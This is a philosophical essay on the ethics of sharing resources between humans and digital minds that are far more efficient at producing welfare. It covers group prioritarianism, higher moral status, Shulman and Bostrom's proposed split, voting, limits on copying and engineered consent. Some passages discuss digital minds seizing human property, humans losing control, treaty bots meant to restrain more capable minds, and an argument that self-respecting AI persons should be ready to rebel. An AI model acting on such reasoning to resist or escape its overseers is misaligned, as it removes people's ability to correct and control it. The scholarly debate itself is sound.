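Hong wanted a reason to preserve humanity that would convince even people who care only about welfare and judge acts by their results. To show how hard this is, Hong supposed that the resources for one happy human could support ten "supers", each with 100 times the human's welfare. Under a principle Hong called *Beneficent Replacement*, replacing one happy human with ten such supers always makes a population better. If we start with 100 humans and replace them one at a time, every step is then an improvement, so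 the best world contains no humans.

The usual theories all accept these steps. If a human with a welfare of 1 is replaced by ten supers with 100 each, total welfare rises by 999. Average welfare also rises, because each super is better off than the human. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for the worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of people's welfare. On that measure the human counts for 1 and the ten supers for 10 × √100 = 100. Even if welfare above the best human level counted for nothing, the ten supers would still count for more than the human, because each would have an excellent life.

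Hong's alternative, *group prioritarianism*, gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. We first add up the welfare within each group and then apply a function g, which rises more and more slowly as the group's welfare grows:

overall good = g(welfare of supers) + g(welfare of humans).

Suppose humans have x per cent of all resources and super-beneficiaries have y per cent, so that x + y = 100. Suppose also that humans get a welfare of x and super-beneficiaries get 1,000y. If g is the square root, we maximise √(1,000y) + √x. At the best split, moving a tiny amount of resources from one group to the other leaves this sum unchanged, so √1,000/(2√y) = 1/(2√x), which gives y = 1,000x. Humans therefore get x = 100/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent of all resources.

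If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the human share falls to about 0.01 per cent. Hong noted that this matches a split in Shulman and Bostrom's paper and called that split their guess, but they offered it only as an illustration.

With a logarithm, humans instead get half of everything, however efficient the supers are. Since log(1000y) = log 1000 + log y, the supers' efficiency only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the best split. A function that flattens even faster, such as −1/w for a group with welfare w, gives humans nearly everything.

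| Function g | Human share if supers are 1,000 times as efficient | If they are 10,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| √w | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| log w | 50% | 50% |
| −1/w | 97% | 99% |

So the idea of priority for groups doesn't determine how much humans should keep. That depends almost entirely on g, and Hong doesn't argue for a particular g.

The result also depends on what counts as a group. The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and something like total utilitarianism if everyone is in the same one. Hong suggested grouping individuals by features that explain large differences in welfare, which would separate humans from supers. But there may be many kinds of digital minds, and if 99 kinds each counted as a group, humans would get 1 per cent under the logarithm instead of half. Hong thought we should identify groups partly by asking which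 distributions seem right. That helps rule out silly groups, such as everyone with exactly Bob's level of welfare, but it also means the theory gives little independent reason to think humans should keep a share.

New groups cause another problem. Because g flattens out, two small groups can count for more than one large group with the same total welfare. Suppose a society with a total welfare of 1,000 starts oppressing bald people a little, and so splits into two groups with welfare of 500 and 499. If g is the square root, overall good rises from about 32 to about 45. To avoid calling this an improvement, Hong held that we can't compare populations that contain different groups. One drawback is that we then can't say the oppression made things worse either.

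By the same rule, a future with humans alone is neither better nor worse than one that also contains supers, so Hong can say that we have no reason to create them. Once supers exist, letting humans die out is worse than sharing the world with them, because the human group has already existed in both cases, which makes them comparable. But Hong must also accept that creating supers and then dying out is no worse than never creating them. Replacing humanity is therefore worse only in comparison with sharing the world, which is a weaker conclusion than many defenders of humanity would want.

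Hong raised another difficulty with a case called "Neglect the masses". The Few are a handful of very well-off royals, and the Masses are an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or add one new royal with a merely okay life. If the Masses have the larger total and g flattens fast enough, we should add the royal.

Neither the square root nor the logarithm flattens fast enough for that. But the logarithm gives a similar result in a slightly different case. Suppose the Masses are a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, and the Few have 500 units between them. Raising the welfare of everyone in the Masses by 1 per cent creates ten billion units, while adding a royal with a welfare of 10 to the Few creates only ten. With natural logarithms, the first option adds about 0.01 to overall good and the second about 0.02,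 so creating the royal ranks higher. With the square root, helping the Masses ranks higher by a wide margin, but the square root also leaves humans with only 0.1 per cent of resources.

Hong considered changing how we add up welfare within a group, so that extra people matter less in a large population. The other response was to accept the result. If large numbers of barely happy beings always took priority, insects might have a claim to everything humans own, and if the best-off group always took priority, supers would have that claim. Hong saw group prioritarianism as a middle course between the two.

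### Could anyone count for more than a human?

Super-patients are possible only if moral status can rise above the human level. Allen Buchanan, whose view Agar set out to challenge, doubts that it can. He thinks of personhood as a threshold that you cross by being able to reason about what to do and to hold others accountable. Reasoning better after that doesn't raise your status. This explains why brilliant people have no more rights than everyone else. It also suggests that a superintelligent machine would be an impressive person, but with no higher moral status than a human.

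Agar replied that there may be more than one threshold. A language school puts students with a range of abilities into the same intermediate class, but moves a student up to the advanced class after a big enough improvement. Similarly, all humans could share one status, and much greater minds could have a higher one. Buchanan objected that nobody has described what this higher threshold would be. Agar thought we should expect that, because if a higher status depends on a form of reasoning we lack, we can't fully understand that reasoning without already having it.

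This explains why we might not know about higher statuses, but it doesn't show that there are any. Agar's argument that they exist relied on a pattern. Rocks have no status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Since reasoning can improve without limit, he thought it would be surprising if the series stopped at us. But three cases are few to generalize from, and only two of them involve beings with any status. Buchanan could also accept the series and say that it ends with beings who can hold one another accountable.

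It is also unclear what a higher status would add if persons are already inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others. According to Agar, Jeff McMahan answers that inviolability comes in degrees. Even if it would be right to kill one innocent person to save a million others, it might still be wrong to kill one super-patient to save a million humans.

Shelly Kagan reached a similar conclusion in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, arguing that the capacities behind moral status come in degrees, so beings with more of them should count for more unless something prevents it. Kagan finds the possibility of beings above us humbling but not unacceptable. Ordinary adults also differ in these capacities, and it is harder to accept that they might differ in status too. Kagan answers that moral rules have to suit people who can't judge one another's minds very precisely,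 so the rules would probably recognise only about half a dozen levels of status, with all ordinary adults on the same one.

This answer may not last in a world with digital minds. Kagan allows that better judges could use more levels, and digital minds might be much better judges than we are. If they could measure our capacities precisely, Kagan would have less reason to put all of us on one level.

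Xihe Ouyang's *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (2024) challenges the main argument for levels of moral status. Kagan argues that if animals had the same status as humans, fairness would require us to spend most of our resources on them, which seems absurd. Ouyang replies that an ancient Chinese emperor would have found it just as absurd to give most of his wealth to ordinary people. The powerful tend to mistake what benefits them for what is right, and humans are very powerful compared with animals.

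If everyone did have equal status, there could be no super-patients, but super-beneficiaries would keep their claims.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

Few people can be certain about population ethics, which concerns who should exist and how many. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the right response to this uncertainty depends on how we combine the rival theories. We could multiply the value that each theory assigns to an option by the chance that the theory is true, and add the results. Suppose that giving everything to super-beneficiaries gains a million units of value if total utilitarianism is true, and loses 1,000 units if a person-affecting view is true. Even if total utilitarianism has a 1 per cent chance of being true and the person-affecting view 99 per cent, the expected value is 10,000 − 990 = 9,010, so by this method we should give them everything. The calculation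 assumes that we can measure value in the same units on both theories, which is doubtful.

Shulman and Bostrom found it more plausible that we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of everything. They didn't specify a method for reaching this result, but a simple one would be to divide resources between moral theories according to how likely each theory is. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of total utilitarianism would still reserve 1 per cent for existing humans.

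## Proposed terms for living together, and the objections to them

Shulman and Bostrom argued that, even without utilitarianism, three principles most people already accept would be enough to make super-beneficiaries hard to live with: states shouldn't discriminate in whom they support, citizens should have equal political power, and people should be free to have children.

Many people have proposed a basic income in case AI puts humans out of work. Paying 10 billion people 10,000 dollars each would cost 100 trillion dollars a year. If a trillion digital minds have an equal claim to that money, everyone gets about 100 dollars a year. A digital mind might live well on that, but a human would starve. Spending the money wherever it buys the most life would be even worse for humans, because digital lives may be much cheaper to support.

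Mathers replied that fair treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many states pay disabled people benefits that nobody else gets, and few people think this is unfair. A state could likewise pay humans more because they need more. In the example, 2,000 dollars for each human would cost 20 trillion dollars, which leaves 80 dollars for each digital mind.

But this works only while the population stays the same. Suppose a digital mind needs 20 dollars a year. The remaining 80 trillion dollars could then support four trillion of them, and their owners could soon create that many. After that, the money that supports one human could instead run a hundred digital minds. The new minds would add to the economy by working, but Shulman and Bostrom expect competition to push their wages down towards the cost of running them. The state would then have to raise most of its money from the owners of land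 and hardware.

Equal votes cause a similar problem. If a digital mind and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber 10 billion humans after 34 days, and could then rewrite the laws on benefits and property. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) thought that digital beings with moral standing should probably have political representation, but warned that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. The problem could arise even if the minds weren't strange or hostile. *Ideas wanted*, an online call for suggestions, raised it for human minds copied into software.

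### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compared three policies:

- **A:** humans get all resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get all resources.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

Shulman and Bostrom compared three policies: (A) giving all resources to humans, (B) giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and (C) giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They wanted to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. If welfare is proportional to resources, a total utilitarian should find C about 99.99 per cent as good as B. Proportionality is a reasonable assumption for software, since twice as much hardware can run twice as many minds. If returns diminish, C is even closer to B in value.

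Shulman and Bostrom also suggested that ordinary humans might find C more than 90 per cent as good as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich. Mathers objected that they never explain how this follows. If human welfare were proportional to resources, C would be only 0.01 per cent as good as A, however rich the world became. The claim holds only if extra resources benefit humans much less once they are rich. Mathers noted that Bostrom had once doubted this, since future humans might find expensive new ways to live far better.

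Suppose digital minds make the economy a million times as large as today's. Under C, humans would have 100 times today's total output. Let x be humans' resources as a multiple of today's output. If their welfare is x/(1 + x), which rises towards a ceiling of 1, C gives them a welfare of 100/101, about 99 per cent of what they would have under A. But if every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of welfare, humans get two of these increases under C and six under A, so C gives them a third of the possible gain over today's level.

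If human welfare has no ceiling, C would provide 90 per cent of the gain only in an economy 10⁴⁰ times the size of today's. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. If those stars were all like the Sun, and output grew in proportion to energy use, capturing all their light would make the economy about 2 × 10³⁴ times as large as today's. C would then provide 88 per cent of the gain. So Shulman and Bostrom's figure is about right if humans share in wealth on that scale, or if human welfare has a ceiling.

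C is attractive to both sides because neither knows who would win a struggle for everything. If human welfare has an upper limit and the losers get nothing, humans do better under C unless they have at least a 99 per cent chance of getting A. Total utilitarians do better under C unless they have at least a 99.99 per cent chance of getting B, and the two chances can't both be that high.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative claims, repeats this comparison and adds three possible minimums for humans: everyone should have access to a fantastically good life, everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and existing humanity should control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. Bostrom and Shulman thought the case for the first was strongest and the case for the last weakest. For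 10 billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to 0.001 per cent in total. In an economy a million times the size of today's, the different shares compare as follows:

| Human share | Value to a total utilitarian, compared with B | Human welfare compared with A, with a ceiling | Human gain over today compared with A, without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99.999% | 91% | 17% |
| 0.01% (policy C) | 99.99% | 99% | 33% |
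| 10% | 90% | over 99.99% | 83% |

A 10 per cent share is therefore much safer for humans, but total utilitarians lose a thousand times as much under it as under C. Bostrom and Shulman pointed out that the compromise could be made easier because total utilitarians don't care where or when welfare occurs. Most of their share could be in distant galaxies, far in the future, which would let humans keep a large share of what is nearby.

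### Would the bargain last?

The reasons for agreeing in advance to give digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent may disappear later. Once digital minds are firmly in control, they no longer risk humans keeping everything. A total utilitarian among them could then gain the remaining 0.01 per cent by taking what humans have.

Humans would also have to keep their share through many upheavals. Bostrom and Shulman warned that wars, revolutions and expropriations might continue at their usual intervals, but measured in the faster time of a digital society. If that society ran a thousand times faster than ours and had one upheaval per century of its own time, a human who lived for 80 years would go through 800 of them. Even if humans had only a 1 per cent chance of losing their property in each upheaval, their chance of keeping it through all 800 would be about 0.03 per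 cent.

Bostrom and Shulman considered "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement. The two sides could build one together, but the less capable side might miss a flaw that the other had hidden in it. Alternatively, the less capable side could design the bot and let the other inspect it. Humans would then have to design a bot that could restrain minds far more capable than their own, so they would probably have to do it early. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warned that people could make such an agreement last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.

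One critic of the *Propositions* pointed out that the bargain doesn't depend on super-beneficiaries. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would also do very well with 99.99 per cent of everything, and humans would still be rich with the rest. The difficulty is making such a deal and knowing that the other side will keep it.

Another idea is to separate the two groups politically, with humans governing the Earth and digital minds governing everywhere else. This would solve the voting problem, but even digital minds with values like ours might not respect the border forever. Many humans, for example, would want to intervene if a small country used up trillions of dollars' worth of resources per person while people elsewhere went without.

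### Equal status and unequal treatment

Shulman and Bostrom also asked whether a bargain that looks good in advance would be morally acceptable in practice. They tested this by asking whether we would accept the same arrangement for humans in similar circumstances. They suggested two principles for beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status if they "differ only in the substrate of their implementation", meaning what their minds run on. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, they have the same moral status if they "differ only in how they came into existence".

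Mathers objected that the first principle doesn't live up to its name. Some philosophers think that only biological neurons can produce consciousness. They could accept the principle and still deny all rights to a perfect digital copy of a human brain, because they think it would not be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman state separately in the *Propositions* that a sufficiently accurate copy would be conscious, but this answers the objection only for people who already agree with them about consciousness.

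Bostrom and Shulman also stress that beings with the same status need not be treated the same way. If only one of two patients can get a life-saving treatment, a doctor might give it to the younger one, who will benefit more. In a more troubling example, the state might limit the political power of illegally made copies to discourage mass copying. The copies would bear this burden even though they didn't choose to be made. Laws that stopped children born outside marriage from inheriting burdened the children in the same way, and most people now consider those laws unjust.

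Bostrom and Shulman add that people may have to narrow the two principles to reach a politically feasible settlement. But if people can narrow a principle when it is unpopular, it does little for a group that most voters dislike. The principles would also do little for humans if digital minds took over, because the principles cover only differences in substrate and origin, and super-beneficiaries would differ from us in other ways too.

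### Limits on copying

To test whether limits on reproduction would be fair, Shulman and Bostrom imagined that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. At one every five minutes, a parent could have about 105,000 babies a year. A few irresponsible parents could bankrupt any welfare system, so societies would probably restrict how many children people could have, perhaps by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child or by issuing a fixed number of permits. If we would accept such rules for ourselves, we can fairly apply them to digital minds.

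This convincingly answers the charge of prejudice, because the rule depends on how fast someone can reproduce, not on what they are made of. Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds also need such rules for their own sake, because a company that creates minds for profit may not care, as a parent would, whether their lives go well.

Shulman and Bostrom applied the same test to voting. If humans could duplicate themselves, we wouldn't let the person who could afford the most duplicates win an election. One solution is for the original and the copies to share a single vote, so that if someone makes nine copies, each of the ten gets a tenth of a vote.

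Making a person and their copies share one vote seems fair on the first day, when they will probably all vote the same way, but less fair after 20 years, when they may have different friends, jobs and opinions. Identical twins get a vote each, and parents don't lose part of theirs when a child grows up. But if copies gain full votes once they have changed enough, people will create minds that differ just enough to qualify. The rule also doesn't cover minds that companies create, since a company has no vote to share.

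### Creating minds that support the bargain

To make the bargain easier to keep, Shulman and Bostrom suggested creating a large majority of happy digital minds who support it and design their successors to support it too. They compared this to how societies already protect minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that it might be wrong to engineer someone's agreement. Parents teach their children to respect institutions, but many people would object to parents editing an embryo's genes to ensure that respect. The paper gave two reasons why digital minds might be different. First, parents can leave a child's genes alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they might as well choose ones with good results. Second, an engineered wish could conflict with a human's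 deeper inclinations and cause guilt or frustration, but designers might be able to add respect for humans to a digital mind with a "light touch" that avoids such conflict.

Some philosophers would allow much more than this. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), Petersen defended creating robots that are as intelligent as humans and want to serve us without pay.

Schwitzgebel and Garza disagreed in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagined Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers gave it an overwhelming desire to fly into the Sun for science. It dies ecstatically three days after it first wakes up. A second probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, learns about other ways to live and eventually chooses the same mission. The two probes may end up with the same values, but only the second had a chance to arrive at different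 ones. Schwitzgebel and Garza concluded that an AI with a humanlike ability to reflect on its values should have time to explore them and perhaps change them.

This is a good answer to Shulman and Bostrom's first defence. Programmers must choose a mind's starting values, but they don't have to make those values permanent. However, if digital minds can change their values, they may stop supporting human privileges, and if they can't, they lack a freedom that Schwitzgebel and Garza think we would owe them. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that minds with this freedom would be less useful and more dangerous to humans, and that it might be wise never to create them.

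In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argued that a mind created only to serve lacks autonomy, even if it is happy and free to leave. Everything it wants depends on what some human wants. It wants to vacuum, for example, only because somebody wants a clean room. Its makers also gave it these desires for their own benefit, which treats it as a tool.

You might reply that this harms nobody, since the servant would otherwise never have existed. Bales answered with Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. That seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life.

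These arguments are weaker against the "light touch". Bales was writing about minds that desire only to serve, and a digital mind could respect human property while having its own friends and ambitions. Bales granted that, on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, making an AI serve humans to some extent need not impair its autonomy. But Bales preferred an account on which the problem is disrespect for someone's agency. An unchangeable wish to protect human privileges, chosen for our benefit, might still be disrespectful even if the mind had many other wishes.

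It also matters what digital minds would have to support. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argued that nobody can rely on self-respecting persons never to act against human interests, and that such persons should be ready to rebel if oppressed badly enough. But a self-respecting digital mind could leave 0.01 per cent of resources to humans, just as many people willingly pay far more in tax to support others. A permanently weaker vote would be harder to accept. Humans could not claim a stronger vote on the grounds that they had created these minds. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argued that creating an AI would probably give us extra obligations to it.

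In the *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman hold that giving an AI specific motivations isn't generally wrong, but they warn against relying on its consent. Designers may have engineered it, or an unusually compliant mind may copy itself to meet demand until its copies form an exploited underclass. They would also avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. The law might not prevent all such cases. The philosopher Chomanski argued that creating AI servants with humanlike moral status may well be immoral but shouldn't be a crime, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile.

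The same critic of the *Propositions* thought the list too often treats AI systems as larger or smaller humans. Suppose a political campaign trains bots to argue for its candidate, and they keep posting long after the election. If the bots have moral status, silencing them might be far worse for them than silencing a human would be, perhaps more like cutting off their air. The critic argued that the mistake was to create minds that want to do something we don't want them to do, and that free speech is the wrong way to think about the conflict. This argument makes the choice of a mind's desires more important than the rights it gets afterwards, so it is harder to avoid engineering those desires.

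Some people will also create digital minds that want independence. They may want a digital partner who is free to leave, or they may upload their own minds and expect to keep their rights. Companies that accepted Bales's argument might create independent minds instead of willing servants. Humans might then choose to give these minds equal votes and property rights, and could lose control without anyone seizing it.

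### Preventing extreme suffering

Shulman and Bostrom wanted any compromise to include limits on technology that could produce suffering very efficiently. People with very different moral views could support such limits, and humans can thrive without creating minds that suffer so badly.

Enforcing this would be difficult, because someone could create and torture a digital mind on a private computer without anybody noticing. Bostrom and Shulman concluded that society needs to be able to monitor any hardware that could run such a mind. A digital inspector could search a computer, report any crime and then erase its memory of everything else. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked. This might protect privacy better than a human search, but it would give whoever controlled the inspectors access to every computer.

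Bostrom and Shulman would extend some monitoring to an AI's private thoughts. A sufficiently powerful mind might imagine a person in enough detail to make that person conscious, and then abuse them. Preventing this would mean limiting freedom of thought, which few people would accept for humans. Bostrom and Shulman's test is to ask what we would accept for ourselves, but it gives less guidance here because no human can create a conscious being just by thinking.

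A ban on torturing digital minds may outlast the human share of resources. A digital majority could gain by taking human property, but it would have its own reasons to keep the ban, because the ban protects digital minds.
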